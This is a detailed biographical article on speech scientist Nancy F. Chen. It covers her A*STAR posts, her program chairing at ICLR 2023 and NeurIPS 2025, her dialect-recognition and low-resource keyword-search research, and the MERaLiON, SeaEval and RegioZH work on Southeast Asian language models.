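# Nancy F. Chen: from speech research at MIT to generative AI at Singapore's A*STAR

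## What posts, offices and honours make up Nancy F. Chen's career?

Nancy F. Chen is a speech and language scientist at the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A\*STAR), Singapore's government research agency. She leads the group on ethical and trustworthy AI at its Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR). She has also helped run two of the main machine learning conferences, ICLR in 2023 and NeurIPS in 2025.

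She began her career in speech recognition, the conversion of spoken words into text by computer. Much of that work dealt with low-resource languages, which have little recorded or transcribed data for training systems. She later moved to large language models (LLMs) and multimodal models. LLMs are trained on large amounts of text to continue, answer or transform text, while multimodal models handle more than one kind of input, such as speech and text. Researchers in both areas compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules.

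### From MIT to Singapore

Chen received her doctorate from MIT and Harvard in 2011. According to her own biography, *Nancy F. Chen*, she did her doctoral research on multilingual speech processing at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. From 2004 to 2008 she held a Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Award from the US National Institutes of Health.

She then joined A\*STAR's Institute for Infocomm Research (I2R) in Singapore. A\*STAR's profiles of her give no starting date, but she was in the country by 2012. A\*STAR's *I²R Staff Profile* lists her place on the local organising committee of a speaker and language recognition workshop in Singapore that year, and a 2012 mentoring award from the Ministry of Education. By 2019 she was leading a team in I2R's Aural and Language Intelligence Department, according to A\*STAR's *L’Oréal Singapore For Women in Science National Fellowship 2019*. The Ministry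 of Education began using speech evaluation software from her team during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A 2025 invited-speaker biography lists Chen as head of I2R's Multimodal Generative AI group, head of its AI for Education programme and a principal investigator at CFAR. She holds several grants under Singapore's National Multimodal LLM Programme as principal investigator, which makes her responsible for the work they fund. She is a senior principal scientist. According to her I2R profile, she has written more than 100 papers and supervised more than 100 students and staff.

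Chen lists consulting work for companies including the speech recognition firm Vlingo, the language-learning company Novo Learning and the defence contractor BAE Systems. Her team's technology also led to a spin-off, nomopai, which helps businesses talk to their customers.

### The 2026 merger and her current title

A\*STAR merged I2R with the Institute of High Performance Computing to form the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC), which began operations on 1 July 2026. Projects from both institutes continue under the new name. CFAR is now one of IAIC's centres, and A\*STAR lists Ivor Tsang as its research director. A\*STAR's *Research Pillars* divides CFAR's work into AI agents, AI for science, optimisation, and ethics and trust. Chen runs the ethics and trust work, which A\*STAR's *Ethical and Trustworthy AI* describes as combining AI research with cognitive and social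 science, law and public policy.

A\*STAR's official pages differ on that post. Her researcher profile, *Nancy F. Chen*, lists her as a group head at CFAR, within IAIC, responsible for the Multimodal Generative AI group and the AI for Education programme. *12 Papers Accepted at EMNLP 2026* (2026), a notice about a language-processing conference, lists her as "Group Lead, ETAI", the abbreviation for the ethics and trust group. An older CFAR page, *Dr Nancy F. Chen*, still lists her at I2R, working on conversational AI.

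The conference notice is the better source because A\*STAR's *News* page dates it to 4 September 2026, while the researcher profile has no date. The profile names IAIC, so somebody edited it around the time of the merger or later, but it lists the same two jobs as the 2025 biography. Most likely A\*STAR updated the institute's name and left the rest alone. Chen herself now describes the generative AI group and the education programme as posts she held previously, so she changed groups at some point between the 2025 biography and September 2026.

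### Program chair at ICLR and NeurIPS

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the people who run a conference's peer review have roughly the power of journal editors in other sciences. Program chairs are at the top of that process. According to NeurIPS's *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines* (2025), reviewers assess each paper, and an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. A senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs, works with them on an initial decision to accept or reject. The senior area chairs then meet the program chairs, who go through the borderline papers, and those where an area chair wants to overrule the reviewers, before the decisions become final. Program chairs also write the rules for authors and reviewers.

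Chen was one of four program chairs of the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), under senior program chair Been Kim, according to ICLR's *Organizers* page. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview*, a third-party count, lists 4,955 submissions and 1,575 acceptances, an acceptance rate of about 32%. ICLR asked area chairs to secure three good-quality reviews for each paper and arranged virtual meetings to settle disagreements over borderline papers.

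The chairs also tried a new policy of conditionally accepting papers that were technically sound but unclear on some ethical point. Acceptance became final only after the authors satisfied the ethics committee. ICLR (2023) reported five such cases. Program chairs' meetings with senior area chairs also covered papers that raised ethical concerns, even where no reviewer had flagged a problem.

More than 5,000 people reviewed for the conference. In *Announcing Notable Reviewers and Area Chairs at ICLR 2023*, Chen (2023) explained how the organisers chose the best of them. They considered punctuality and expertise. They also considered tact, reasoning that authors are more likely to accept polite criticism. Piotr Koniusz, one of the area chairs on her list, became her fellow program chair at NeurIPS two years later.

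NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, was a much bigger job. Chen shared it with Koniusz, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Razvan Pascanu and Hsuan-Tien Lin. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions, against 9,467 for the conference in 2020, and accepted 5,290 of them, or 24.52%. That took 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, which works out at about 108 papers for each senior area chair. The chairs admitted that growth had made the process noisier. They had to recruit many first-time area chairs, and they relied less on letting reviewers bid for papers, because there was evidence that some people were abusing the system. (The growth has not stopped: *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) puts submissions for 2026 at 30,709.)

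Their main reform concerned careless reviewers. Every submission had to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues (2025) then added two penalties in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*. If a reviewer was late, neither they nor their co-authors could see the reviews of their own papers until the reviewer had finished. At worst, they lost the first five days of the period for replying to criticism. If a reviewer was grossly negligent, for example by failing to fix a placeholder review after a warning, the chairs could reject the reviewer's own papers.

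They used that last power in 11 cases. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, a paper on peer review at another machine learning conference, ICML, argues that outright rejection is too blunt. A similar rule at the computer vision conference CVPR led to 19 rejections, but Zhong points out that organisers can use so harsh a penalty only where the evidence is beyond dispute. Most bad reviews are lazy or mistaken, and such a rule does not cover them. The objection also applies to NeurIPS, where 11 cases among some 20,000 reviewers can't have changed much directly. The rule on late reviews is closer to the graduated penalties Zhong wants, though it punishes lateness rather than poor quality.

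### Disputes over the 2025 decisions

Complaints began as soon as NeurIPS announced its decisions in September 2025. In *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*, a forum user, root (2025), collected reports of papers rejected despite uniformly positive scores, supposedly because the venue had run out of room. An anonymous post proves little, but Zhong cites public posts by two NeurIPS senior area chairs, Ahmad Beirami and Atlas Wang, who also objected to rejecting papers for lack of space.

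The chairs replied that space had played a "negligible role compared to scientific merit", and that the number of accepted papers was well below the venue's capacity. They also confirmed that they had told senior area chairs about the limit and had monitored it closely. Both sides may be right, since a senior area chair who knew about the limit could have rejected a good paper because of it, even if the final total was below capacity. The published figures do not show how often that happened.

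Other authors complained that an area chair had raised a new objection after the reviewers were done, leaving them no chance to answer it. The chairs acknowledged that they had rejected some highly rated papers because of such objections, when the senior area chair found the evidence convincing, and said they regretted the disappointment. They argued that letting every author reply again would have added weeks to a fixed timetable.

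Another problem surfaced after the conference. In January 2026 the startup GPTZero announced that it had checked more than 4,000 accepted papers and found invented or garbled citations in at least 53, as Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. GPTZero sells detection software, so it had an interest in the result, though it told Goldman that a staff member had verified each flagged citation by hand. The chairs' policy on language models (NeurIPS, 2025) let authors use any tool but held them responsible for every word and reference. Authors had to describe a language model's role only if it was an important or unusual part of the method, and reviewers could not show submissions to one. The policy gave unchecked, machine-generated references as an example of a violation that could keep a paper from being published.

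The NeurIPS board responded instead of the program chairs. It said that reviewers had been instructed to flag such errors, that the findings needed more study, and that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. That last point is fair as far as the science goes, since an author may have used a language model only to format a real reference. But it is much milder than the policy, which made authors responsible for checking their references.

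### Societies and journals

Chen's other offices are mostly in speech and signal processing. She was an elected board member of the International Speech Communication Association (ISCA) from 2021 to 2025, and she lists her term on the board of governors of the Asia-Pacific Signal and Information Processing Association (APSIPA) as 2024 to 2026. She sat on the speech and language technical committee of the engineering society IEEE from 2016 to 2021.

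Chen has worked longest with the journal *IEEE/ACM Transactions on Audio, Speech, and Language Processing*, where she became an associate editor in 2020 and a senior editor in 2023. She has been an associate editor of *Computer Speech and Language* since 2021 and previously held editorial posts at *IEEE Signal Processing Letters* and *Neurocomputing*.

### Honours

Going by published numbers, the ISCA fellowship is the most selective of Chen's recent honours. ISCA (2025) elected eight fellows from 13 candidates that year and cited Chen for "multilingual speech processing, multimodal human-machine communication, and AI technology deployment". The new fellows also included Thomas Quatieri of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Chen did her doctoral research.

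Chen's employer made her an A\*STAR Fellow in 2023, in the first group to receive the title, for contributions to the scientific community in Singapore and abroad. That year she also became one of five new Distinguished Lecturers of the IEEE Signal Processing Society, a two-year appointment. Through the programme, the society helps pay for its local chapters to bring in well-known researchers as speakers, according to its announcement, *SPS Announces 2023 Class of Distinguished Lecturers and Distinguished Industry Speakers* (2023). In February 2023 Chen lectured on language generation to the society's Madras section and to students at IIT Kharagpur.

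In 2019, Chen received the L'Oréal Singapore For Women in Science National Fellowship, which also carries UNESCO's name, in the physical and engineering sciences category for her work on conversational AI. A\*STAR lists five papers from that year alongside the award, including one on software that follows conversations between nurses and patients about symptoms.

Chen is also a Smart Nation Fellow, a role closer to a secondment than a prize. Fellows apply to spend three to twelve months on projects at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, or to work as part-time consultants, according to GovTech's *Smart Nation Fellowship Programme*. The government set up the scheme to attract technologists from companies, universities and overseas, according to *New Smart Nation Fellowship Programme*, a release from the digital ministry (MDDI). Chen gives no dates or project for her own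 fellowship.

The 2025 biography on *invited speakers* lists paper awards for her work on forensics (ICASSP 2011), education (APSIPA 2016), social media (SIGDIAL 2021), neuroscience (MICCAI 2021) and healthcare (EMNLP 2023). At ACL 2024, her research on large language models won an Area Chair Award and a best paper award for cross-cultural considerations in language processing.

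## What did she work on before large language models?

For her doctorate, Chen studied how pronunciation differs between dialects. In Singapore, she moved on to searching recordings in low-resource languages, and her team later built software that assesses how learners speak.

### A dialect recogniser that gives reasons

Chen wrote her thesis in the Harvard-MIT Division of Health Sciences and Technology, supervised by Joseph P. Campbell of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The thesis, *Characterizing phonetic transformations and fine-grained acoustic differences across dialects* (Chen, 2011), addressed a problem that lay between linguistics and engineering. Linguists describe dialects through phonetic rules, for example that many British speakers drop the r in "part". They find these rules largely by hand, which is slow and limits how much speech they can study, so they may miss a rule or define it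 too narrowly. Engineers had programs that could tell dialects apart in large amounts of audio, but the programs rarely showed which pronunciations distinguished them.

That doesn't matter for many uses, but Chen says it does for some, such as language learning, where a student needs to know which sound to change, and forensic work, where an expert has to justify a conclusion on phonetic grounds. The US Department of Defense sponsored the Lincoln Laboratory research, and one of the linguists who helped with it came from the Secret Service.

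Two standard methods illustrate the difficulty. A Gaussian mixture model summarises the overall sound of a dialect statistically, without showing where in the speech the differences occur. Another method converts speech into phones, the sounds that make up words, and counts how often one phone follows another. The vowel of "park" often comes before an r sound in American English but rarely in British English, so the counts help to separate the two. But they don't provide a rule that a linguist could read and check.

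### How the model handles a missing sound

In the notation Chen used, an American says "part" as [p aa r t] and a British speaker says [p aa t], where [aa] is the vowel. Her model takes the expected American phones from a pronunciation dictionary and compares them with the phones the British speaker produced.

It does this with a hidden Markov model, a standard tool in speech recognition. Such a model is a chain of hidden states that each produce something observable. It has one set of probabilities for moving between states and another for what each state produces. Here the states are the expected American phones and the observations are the British ones. The traditional version fails on "part" because the state for [r] has no British phone to produce.

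In a later journal paper, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2013), in *Characterizing Phonetic Transformations and Acoustic Differences Across English Dialects*, describe the solution, which was to add new routes through the chain:

- A jump over a state is a deletion. For British "part", the path runs from [p] to [aa] and then jumps over [r] to [t].
- Each expected phone has a spare state after it, which can produce an extra sound. A move into the spare state is an insertion.
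- All other moves are ordinary steps. The state at the end of one may produce the expected phone or a different one, which is a substitution.

The model estimates the probability P(next state, type of move | current state), so it also learns the type of change. Training starts with rough probabilities and uses them to calculate how likely each path is for the words in the data. The expected number of times each move occurs then gives new probabilities, and the process repeats until the probabilities settle. If British speakers often leave out [r], the jump over [r] ends up with a high probability.

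That shows how often a sound disappears, but a rule must also specify when. The program therefore tests yes-or-no questions about the neighbouring phones and keeps whichever makes the data most probable. Suppose the recordings contain 100 cases of [r] before a consonant, 90 of them dropped, and 100 before a vowel, 5 of them dropped. A single probability of 47.5% fits neither group. Splitting the cases by the question "is the next phone a consonant?" gives 90% and 5%, which fit much better, so the program would keep that split.

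Deletions needed one more change. The usual technique groups states by the phones on either side of them. In "part", the jump over [r] starts from [aa], whose neighbours are [p] and [r], so [t], the consonant that matters, is left out. As a result, the model learned separate rules for [r] dropping after the vowel of "park" and after the vowel of "court". Chen and her colleagues instead grouped the jumps themselves, taking into account the phone on which each jump lands, and the model learned the general rule that [r] drops before a consonant.

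They also built an acoustic version for differences too small to turn one phone into another. For instance, Americans release more air on the p of "pray" than on the p of "spray", but speakers of Indian English may not. The acoustic version has the same structure but uses measurements of the sound instead of phone labels.

### What the tests found

The first test was to convert American pronunciation into British. The data came from British speakers reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud, with 92 speakers for training and 48 for testing. The results were scored by phone error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra phones as a share of the phones in the true pronunciation. Using the American pronunciation unchanged gave an error rate of 21.7%. The model cut this to 15.1% when it ignored neighbouring phones and to 9.0% when it used them. Grouping the jumps reduced missing phones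 from 2.1% to 1.4%, but extra phones rose from 1.9% to 2.6% and the total error rate stayed the same. Chen and colleagues suspected that the more detailed model had too little data for its extra parameters.

The second test, telling African American Vernacular English from other American English in conversation, was harder. The team took recordings from StoryCorps, an oral history project, and chose only conversations between friends or relatives who shared a dialect, since people may suppress their dialect with outsiders. They labelled speakers by self-reported race, a rough substitute for dialect because not every African American speaks the vernacular. Still, native speakers could hear a difference in preliminary listening tests.

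The measure here was equal error rate. Making a recogniser stricter causes it to miss more speakers of the target dialect but wrongly accept fewer others. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where these two rates match. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

The third test used the same recordings to check whether each system could locate the places where a speaker followed one of the linguists' rules. The score, called the F-measure, combines precision (the share of the places a system identifies that are correct) with recall (the share of the real places that it identifies). It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

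| System | Equal error rate (lower is better) | F-measure for locating rules (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen's acoustic model | 9.97% | 0.126 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 10.56% | 0.059 |
| Earlier acoustic model without context | 10.78% | 0.054 |
| Phone-sequence model | 13.45% | 0.052 |
| Chen's best phone-based model | 23.3% | 0.073 |

On recognition, the acoustic model performed about as well as the standard systems. Chen and colleagues call the acoustic systems' results similar, and with only 28 speakers in the test set, a gap of 0.6 percentage points means little. *Analyzing and Interpreting Automatically Learned Rules Across Dialects*, a 2012 conference paper by Chen, Shen and Campbell, had reported 10.73% for the acoustic model, almost the same as for the competing systems. The phone-based version had done very well on British English, but it was far worse than any of these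 systems at recognition. One likely reason is that it used only a single best guess for each phone, and so lost finer acoustic detail.

The acoustic model was more useful in combination with the phone-sequence model. Adding its scores lowered that system's error rate from 13.45% to 7.2%, which suggests that the two models captured different information. *Informative dialect recognition using context-dependent pronunciation modeling* (2011) had already reported a similar benefit on four Arabic dialects, with improvements of 21% to 36% from combining the phone-based approach with standard systems. Chen and colleagues later found that Arabic dialects also differ greatly in vocabulary, which a model of pronunciation does not capture.

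Chen's acoustic model located the dialect rules with an F-measure of 0.126, more than twice the chance level of 0.055. Both figures are low because the target was very rare. The chance level implies that only about 3% of the speech segments matched a rule. The standard systems could tell the dialects apart about as well as Chen's, but they located the rules at roughly chance level. From this comparison, Chen and her co-authors concluded that modelling the rules explicitly helps to find them. However, her models had word transcripts in training and the standard ones did not, so some of the advantage may have come from the transcripts.

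The linguists' list was also imperfect. Under one of its rules, the vowel in "like" and "my" loses its final glide before a consonant, so "my" sounds more like "mah". In the recordings, this change was no more common among the African American speakers than among the others. The acoustic model suggested a narrower rule, in which the change depends on which consonant follows. In one recording of the phrase "like my mother and my grandmother", the speaker changed the vowel only in the first "my", before an m. Chen and colleagues present this as a lead for phoneticians to follow up.

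The biggest practical limit was the need for word transcripts, which the model used to look up the expected phones. The team examined more than a dozen dialect collections, found almost none suitable, and had to build their own from StoryCorps. Preliminary work on Spanish and Mandarin was encouraging, but they lacked the resources to continue it.

Once trained, the model could work without transcripts. Its reported retrieval score was 45.02% without them and 47.27% with them. These scores are much higher than 0.126 because this test considered only sounds to which a rule could apply. Chen and colleagues argued that this made the method practical for forensic recordings, which often have no transcript. But the test still used the start and end of each sound from the transcribed version, so a recording with no transcript would be harder.

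### Searching speech in low-resource languages

The central problem of Chen's next project was that most languages have far fewer transcripts than English. The project was on keyword search, which means finding every place in a set of recordings where somebody says a given word or phrase. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called Babel to make keyword search systems quick to build for any language. Fiscus and Chen (2013) point out in *Overview of the NIST Open Keyword Search 2013 Evaluation Workshop* that the world has over 7,000 languages, more than 300 of them with over a million speakers, but that researchers had studied most speech technology in only a few.

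The US standards agency NIST tested the systems each year on telephone conversations in a "surprise" language. The languages were Vietnamese in 2013, Tamil in 2014 and Swahili in 2015, according to NIST's *Open Keyword Search Evaluation* (2013). In the first round, teams had four weeks to build a system and one week to search the recordings after NIST released the keywords. The Babel teams had practised on four other languages, but anyone could enter the surprise round.

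NIST's *OpenKWS13 Keyword Search Evaluation Plan* (2013) sets out the scoring, which penalises both missed keywords and false alarms:

score = 1 − (miss rate + 999.9 × false alarm rate)

Both rates are averages over all the keywords, and the false alarm rate is roughly the number of false alarms per second of speech. The multiplier is large because any one keyword is rare. In ten hours of speech, one false alarm lowers a keyword's score by about 0.03. Missing one occurrence lowers the score by 0.2 if the keyword occurs five times, and by 1 if it occurs only once. A perfect system scores 1, a system that outputs nothing scores 0, and one with too many false alarms can score below 0.

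*Strategies for Vietnamese keyword search* (Chen, Sivadas and colleagues, 2014) reports that Chen's team scored 0.4742 by combining three systems. The benchmark for Babel participants was 0.3. Some Vietnamese tones give the voice a creaky quality, so the team added measurements of creakiness to the usual ones for pitch, for a relative gain of 17.7%. Because a recogniser's dictionary often lacks foreign loan words, they also wrote rules for how Vietnamese speakers pronounce them. On searches for such words, the rules beat statistical methods by about 15% to 37%.

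Tamil raised a different problem, since a fixed list of whole words covers the language poorly. In *Unsupervised data selection and word-morph mixed language model for tamil low-resource keyword* (Ni, Leung and colleagues, 2015), a team that included Chen used a language model that mixed whole words with meaningful parts of words. The team also worked on choosing training speech automatically. Chen was first author of the team's paper on Swahili the following year.

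The 2016 evaluation, on Georgian, had the most demanding schedule. NIST's *OpenKWS16 Evaluation* gave teams one week to build their main system. They had 80 hours of training audio, only half of it transcribed, and no pronunciation dictionary, though NIST supplied data from 24 earlier Babel languages. Ten teams took part, according to *The Kaldi OpenKWS System* (Trmal, Wiesner and colleagues, 2017).

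Chen's team again relied on phonetics. Georgian has ejectives, consonants that speakers make with a closed, raised larynx. The team improved results by 11.9% by combining measurements that captured these sounds with standard ones. Phonetics also helped them choose which earlier languages to train on. A third of the languages, picked to cover a wide range of sounds, worked about as well as all of them, which matters when a team has only a week.

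Their most striking result came from an experiment with 24 minutes of transcribed Georgian. In *Low-resource spoken keyword search strategies in georgian inspired by distinctive feature theory*, Chen, Lim and colleagues (2017) added transcriptions by people who did not know the language and wrote down what they thought they heard. A statistical model of the likely mishearings turned these into probable Georgian phones. The search score rose by 118% over the baseline, but a system trained on 24 minutes of speech probably started from a very low score, so the percentage doesn't show that the result was good enough to use.

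Chen's own biography describes her team, which spanned several continents, as "one of the top performers" in the evaluations from 2013 to 2016. The Vietnamese score is consistent with that, but it shows only that the team beat a benchmark, not that it ranked near the top. NIST's *OpenKWS 13 AGENDA* (2013) lists a 25-minute talk by a team called SINGA, presumably the Singapore one, while six of the twelve teams had 15 minutes. The longer slot is slight evidence of a strong result, as the agenda gives no scores or rankings.

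### Speech software for schools

The speech evaluation software that the Ministry of Education adopted during the pandemic assesses how well a learner speaks. According to Chen's biography, it supported home-based learning, but its use doesn't show whether pupils' speech improved.

A better documented project is SingaKids, an AI tutor that asks children to describe a picture in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil. Chen led it, with partners at the National Institute of Education and two universities. Most pupils in Singapore speak English at home, and many parents are not fluent in the other languages, so AI Singapore's *SingaKids Pic2Speak* describes the tutor as a way to give children practice outside the classroom. Teachers would also get more information about each child's progress.

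The design shares an idea with Chen's thesis, in which she had named language learning as a use for explicit feedback. The team wanted the software to analyse the pronunciation, rhythm, intonation and meaning of a child's speech separately, so that the tutor could give more specific feedback than a single mark. The tutor also estimates from the child's voice whether they are still engaged. Audio is less intrusive than video, but it still means recording young children at home.

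According to A\*STAR's *SingaKids AI Tutor*, the tutor is for children aged six to eight and adapts its teaching as they talk. Because language models can generate false statements, the team also worked on ways to control what the tutor tells children. Researchers from the National Institute of Education ran user studies in local primary schools, but A\*STAR's account gives no results, so it is hard to judge how much the children learned. A\*STAR put the tutor on public display from August to December 2025 and is extending it to maths and science.

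## What has she led in generative AI, and what is her part in Singapore's national programme?

Since 2023, much of Chen's research has dealt with how well language models handle Southeast Asian languages and cultures. Some of it is part of the National Multimodal LLM Programme (NMLP), through which Singapore funds its own language models.

### The national programme

Singapore announced the NMLP on 4 December 2023. According to A\*STAR's *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023), the National Research Foundation provided S$70 million for two years. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the country's digital industries, runs the programme with AI Singapore and A\*STAR. The partners' main argument for it was that most LLMs come from Western countries, whose values and norms differ from those of Southeast Asia. They also wanted to train local researchers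 and help businesses use the technology.

The original plan centred on SEA-LION, AI Singapore's open-source text model. AI Singapore would enlarge it to 30 to 50 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and A\*STAR's speech research would help it handle speech as well as text. Instead, the programme produced two families of models. A\*STAR launched its own, MERaLiON, in December 2024, and IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* now describes SEA-LION and MERaLiON as Singapore's national LLMs. SEA-LION has reached 120 billion parameters because AI Singapore now adapts large open models from Nvidia.

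The two-year programme should have ended in late 2025. IMDA's page, last updated on 8 January 2026, still describes it as a two-year initiative and mentions no successor, but work has continued. A new version of MERaLiON came out in May 2026, and papers from that autumn credit NMLP grants. IMDA also supports a consortium that is looking for uses for MERaLiON, such as multilingual customer support. Its first 12 members include DBS Bank, Grab and Microsoft.

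### Who leads MERaLiON

A\*STAR credits Chen with "multiple grants" under the NMLP "in addition to leading research efforts for MERaLiON", though this does not mean that she heads either one. Aw Ai Ti, who runs IAIC's Aural and Language Intelligence Department, leads MERaLiON and oversees the development of its models, according to A\*STAR's *Ai Ti Aw*. Aw is also co-principal investigator of the whole NMLP, a title that A\*STAR does not give Chen.

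The author lists fit this division of labour. Aw is an author of the report on MERaLiON's text model, *MERaLiON-TextLLM*, as is Zhengyuan Liu, the technical lead of Chen's generative AI group, but Chen is not. On his page, *Zhengyuan Liu*, Liu describes his MERaLiON work as improving the models' knowledge and reasoning. Chen therefore probably works more on researching how models reason and how to test them than on building the released models.

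Two of her 2026 papers are examples of the reasoning work. InfoDensity rewards a model for reducing its uncertainty quickly as it works through a problem, whereas a simpler method would just reward short reasoning. The second is about how to divide a fixed budget between example answers for a model to imitate and feedback on the model's own answers. According to A\*STAR's summary, a broad range of splits work nearly as well as the best one.

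It isn't clear which NMLP grants are hers. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of regional Chinese that Chen co-wrote, credits awards AISG-NMLP-2024-003 and AISG-NMLP-2024-004. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated conversations that she also co-wrote, credits only the second. Neither paper names the holder of a grant, and both have co-authors at other institutions who could hold one. AI Singapore names Chen as lead principal investigator of SingaKids, the tutor for schoolchildren, but this alone doesn't show that SingaKids is an NMLP project.

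### How MERaLiON handles speech

The simplest way to make a language model respond to speech is to transcribe the recording and give the model the transcript. But a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone and any background noise. MERaLiON connects the audio to the language model directly. *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (2026) sets out the design of version 2, which has three parts:

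- A speech encoder, taken from OpenAI's Whisper, converts the recording into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe the sound.
- An adapter, a small network, shortens the series and converts each vector into the form that the language model uses for words. Each of the resulting vectors covers about 300 milliseconds, so a 30-second clip becomes about 100 of them.
- A language model, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 with extra training on Southeast Asian languages, takes these vectors together with the user's instruction and writes the answer.

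The "Omni" edition of version 2 added an image encoder, connected in the same way. Version 3, announced in May 2026, extends the audio model's understanding of speech and other sounds across Southeast Asian languages, according to TechNode Global (2026). It can run on local devices, including computers with Apple chips.

The most detailed recent comparison of MERaLiON with other models covers version 2. *SEA-SPEECHBENCH* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested audio models on nine tasks in 11 languages, with more than 97,000 samples. It is not independent, since most of its authors work at IAIC and Aw is one of them, but it reports many results in which MERaLiON loses to other models.

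The table gives scores for instructions written in English. The recognition error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words, or characters in languages that don't put spaces between words. IMDA lists MERaLiON as supporting only seven of the 11 languages, so the second column averages the scores for those seven.

| Model | Recognition errors, 11 languages (lower is better) | Recognition errors, MERaLiON's 7 languages (lower is better) | Questions about speech (out of 100) | Emotion (out of 100) | Speaker's gender (out of 100) |
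|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-2 (10B) | 30% | 16% | 82.0 | 18.7 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni (30B) | 56% | 16% | 85.8 | 15.9 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 12% | 92.3 | 19.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 16% | 86.7 | 17.0 | 59.4 |

Liao and colleagues rank MERaLiON-2 first among the open models for speech recognition, and it does have the best average across the 11 languages. But it only ties with Qwen3-Omni, an open model from China's Alibaba, on the languages MERaLiON-2 was built for. Its overall lead comes mostly from Khmer and Burmese, where it does badly but Qwen3-Omni does much worse. Both commercial models date from 2025 or earlier, so MERaLiON would probably compare less well with current ones.

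The emotion score is low, although the model's name stands for "Multimodal Empathetic Reasoning and Learning in One Network". Guessing among the test's nine emotions would score about 11. Most other models did little better than MERaLiON, but Kimi-Audio, another open model, reached 36.9. A\*STAR has a separate model for recognising emotions. In *MERaLiON-SER* (2025), it recognised between 54% and 70% of emotions in Singapore's languages, depending on the setting, compared with 43% to 60% for MERaLiON-2.

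MERaLiON-2 was also poor at finding when something was said in a recording. Its score fell from 22 out of 100 on clips of up to 30 seconds to under 5 on clips of two to three minutes, though no model scored above 5.4 at that length. On translation into English, it scored slightly lower than a simpler method, which transcribes speech with Whisper and passes the transcript to a text model. That text model was newer and larger than MERaLiON's, so the result is weak evidence against the direct design, but it suggests that the design offers no great advantage when only the words matter.

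### SeaEval: the same question in several languages

Chen, Aw, Liu and other colleagues released the SeaEval benchmark in 2023 and published it in 2024. It has 28 datasets in seven languages. The team made seven of the datasets to test cultural reasoning and whether a model's answers agree across languages, according to A\*STAR's *Dissolving cross-cultural boundaries* (2025).

For the second purpose, the team needed the same questions in every language. The consistency score is the share of questions to which the model gives the same answer in every language of a group, averaged over all possible groups of the same size.

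Suppose the correct answer to a question is B, and a model answers B in English, Chinese and Indonesian but C in Vietnamese. Four languages make six pairs, and the answers agree in three of them, so consistency is 50%. With groups of three languages, the answers agree in only one of the four groups, so consistency is 25%. Accuracy is 75% either way. If the model had answered C in every language, its consistency would have been 100% and its accuracy zero, which is why SeaEval reports accuracy as well.

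GPT-4, then among the best models, performed more than 10% worse when the questions were in languages such as Vietnamese instead of English. Models also changed their answers when the team reordered the options or reworded the instructions.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but in 2026 Liao and colleagues found a related problem in newer audio models. They kept the recordings the same and changed only the language of the written instructions. The models did about as well with Chinese and Indonesian instructions as with English ones, but far worse with Burmese, Tamil and Khmer, by as much as 41 percentage points.

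A\*STAR has also used SeaEval on its own models. *MERaLiON-TextLLM* (Huang, Vangani and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained further on English, Chinese and Indonesian text. This model averaged 71.7% on SeaEval's general-knowledge questions, compared with 69.0% for Meta's version and 90.0% for GPT-4o. In Malay, which was not among the three main training languages, it scored 61.3%, below Meta's 64.7%. It also averaged slightly lower than Meta's version on SeaEval's logic questions.

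### RegioZH: five kinds of Chinese

Like Chen's thesis, RegioZH deals with variation within one language, but in meaning rather than pronunciation. In Mainland China, for example, the phrase "plant grass" can mean making someone want a product. In Singapore and Malaysia, "kick ball" can be an order for Milo, a chocolate drink.

Zheng and colleagues had native speakers write multiple-choice questions about such expressions for Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Three linguists checked each question for ambiguity, leaving 2,607 questions. A question can have several correct options, and a model scores only if it chooses all of them and no others. The researchers tested 11 models without giving them any examples.

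| Region | Average of 11 models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 73.6% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 57.7% | 79.5% |

Each region had its own questions. People did almost as well on Singapore's as on Taiwan's, but the models' average was 29 points lower, which suggests that the drop wasn't simply due to harder questions. In each of the other four regions, at least one model came within five points of the human score, but in Singapore the best model, GPT-5.1, was almost 22 points behind. (OpenAI has released newer models since, so the gap may have narrowed.) Models made for Southeast Asia had no clear advantage, and the SEA-LION model in the test scored only 36.9% on Singapore's questions.

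To find out where the models go wrong, the team measured attention in one Chinese model, GLM-4. Attention is the weight a model gives each word when producing its output. Local expressions from Singapore received more attention in the final layer than those from the other three regions analysed. Yet when GLM-4 got a Singapore question wrong, it could explain the local terms correctly only 40% of the time, and it was badly overconfident on these questions. The model seems to detect that a word is important without having learned its local meaning.

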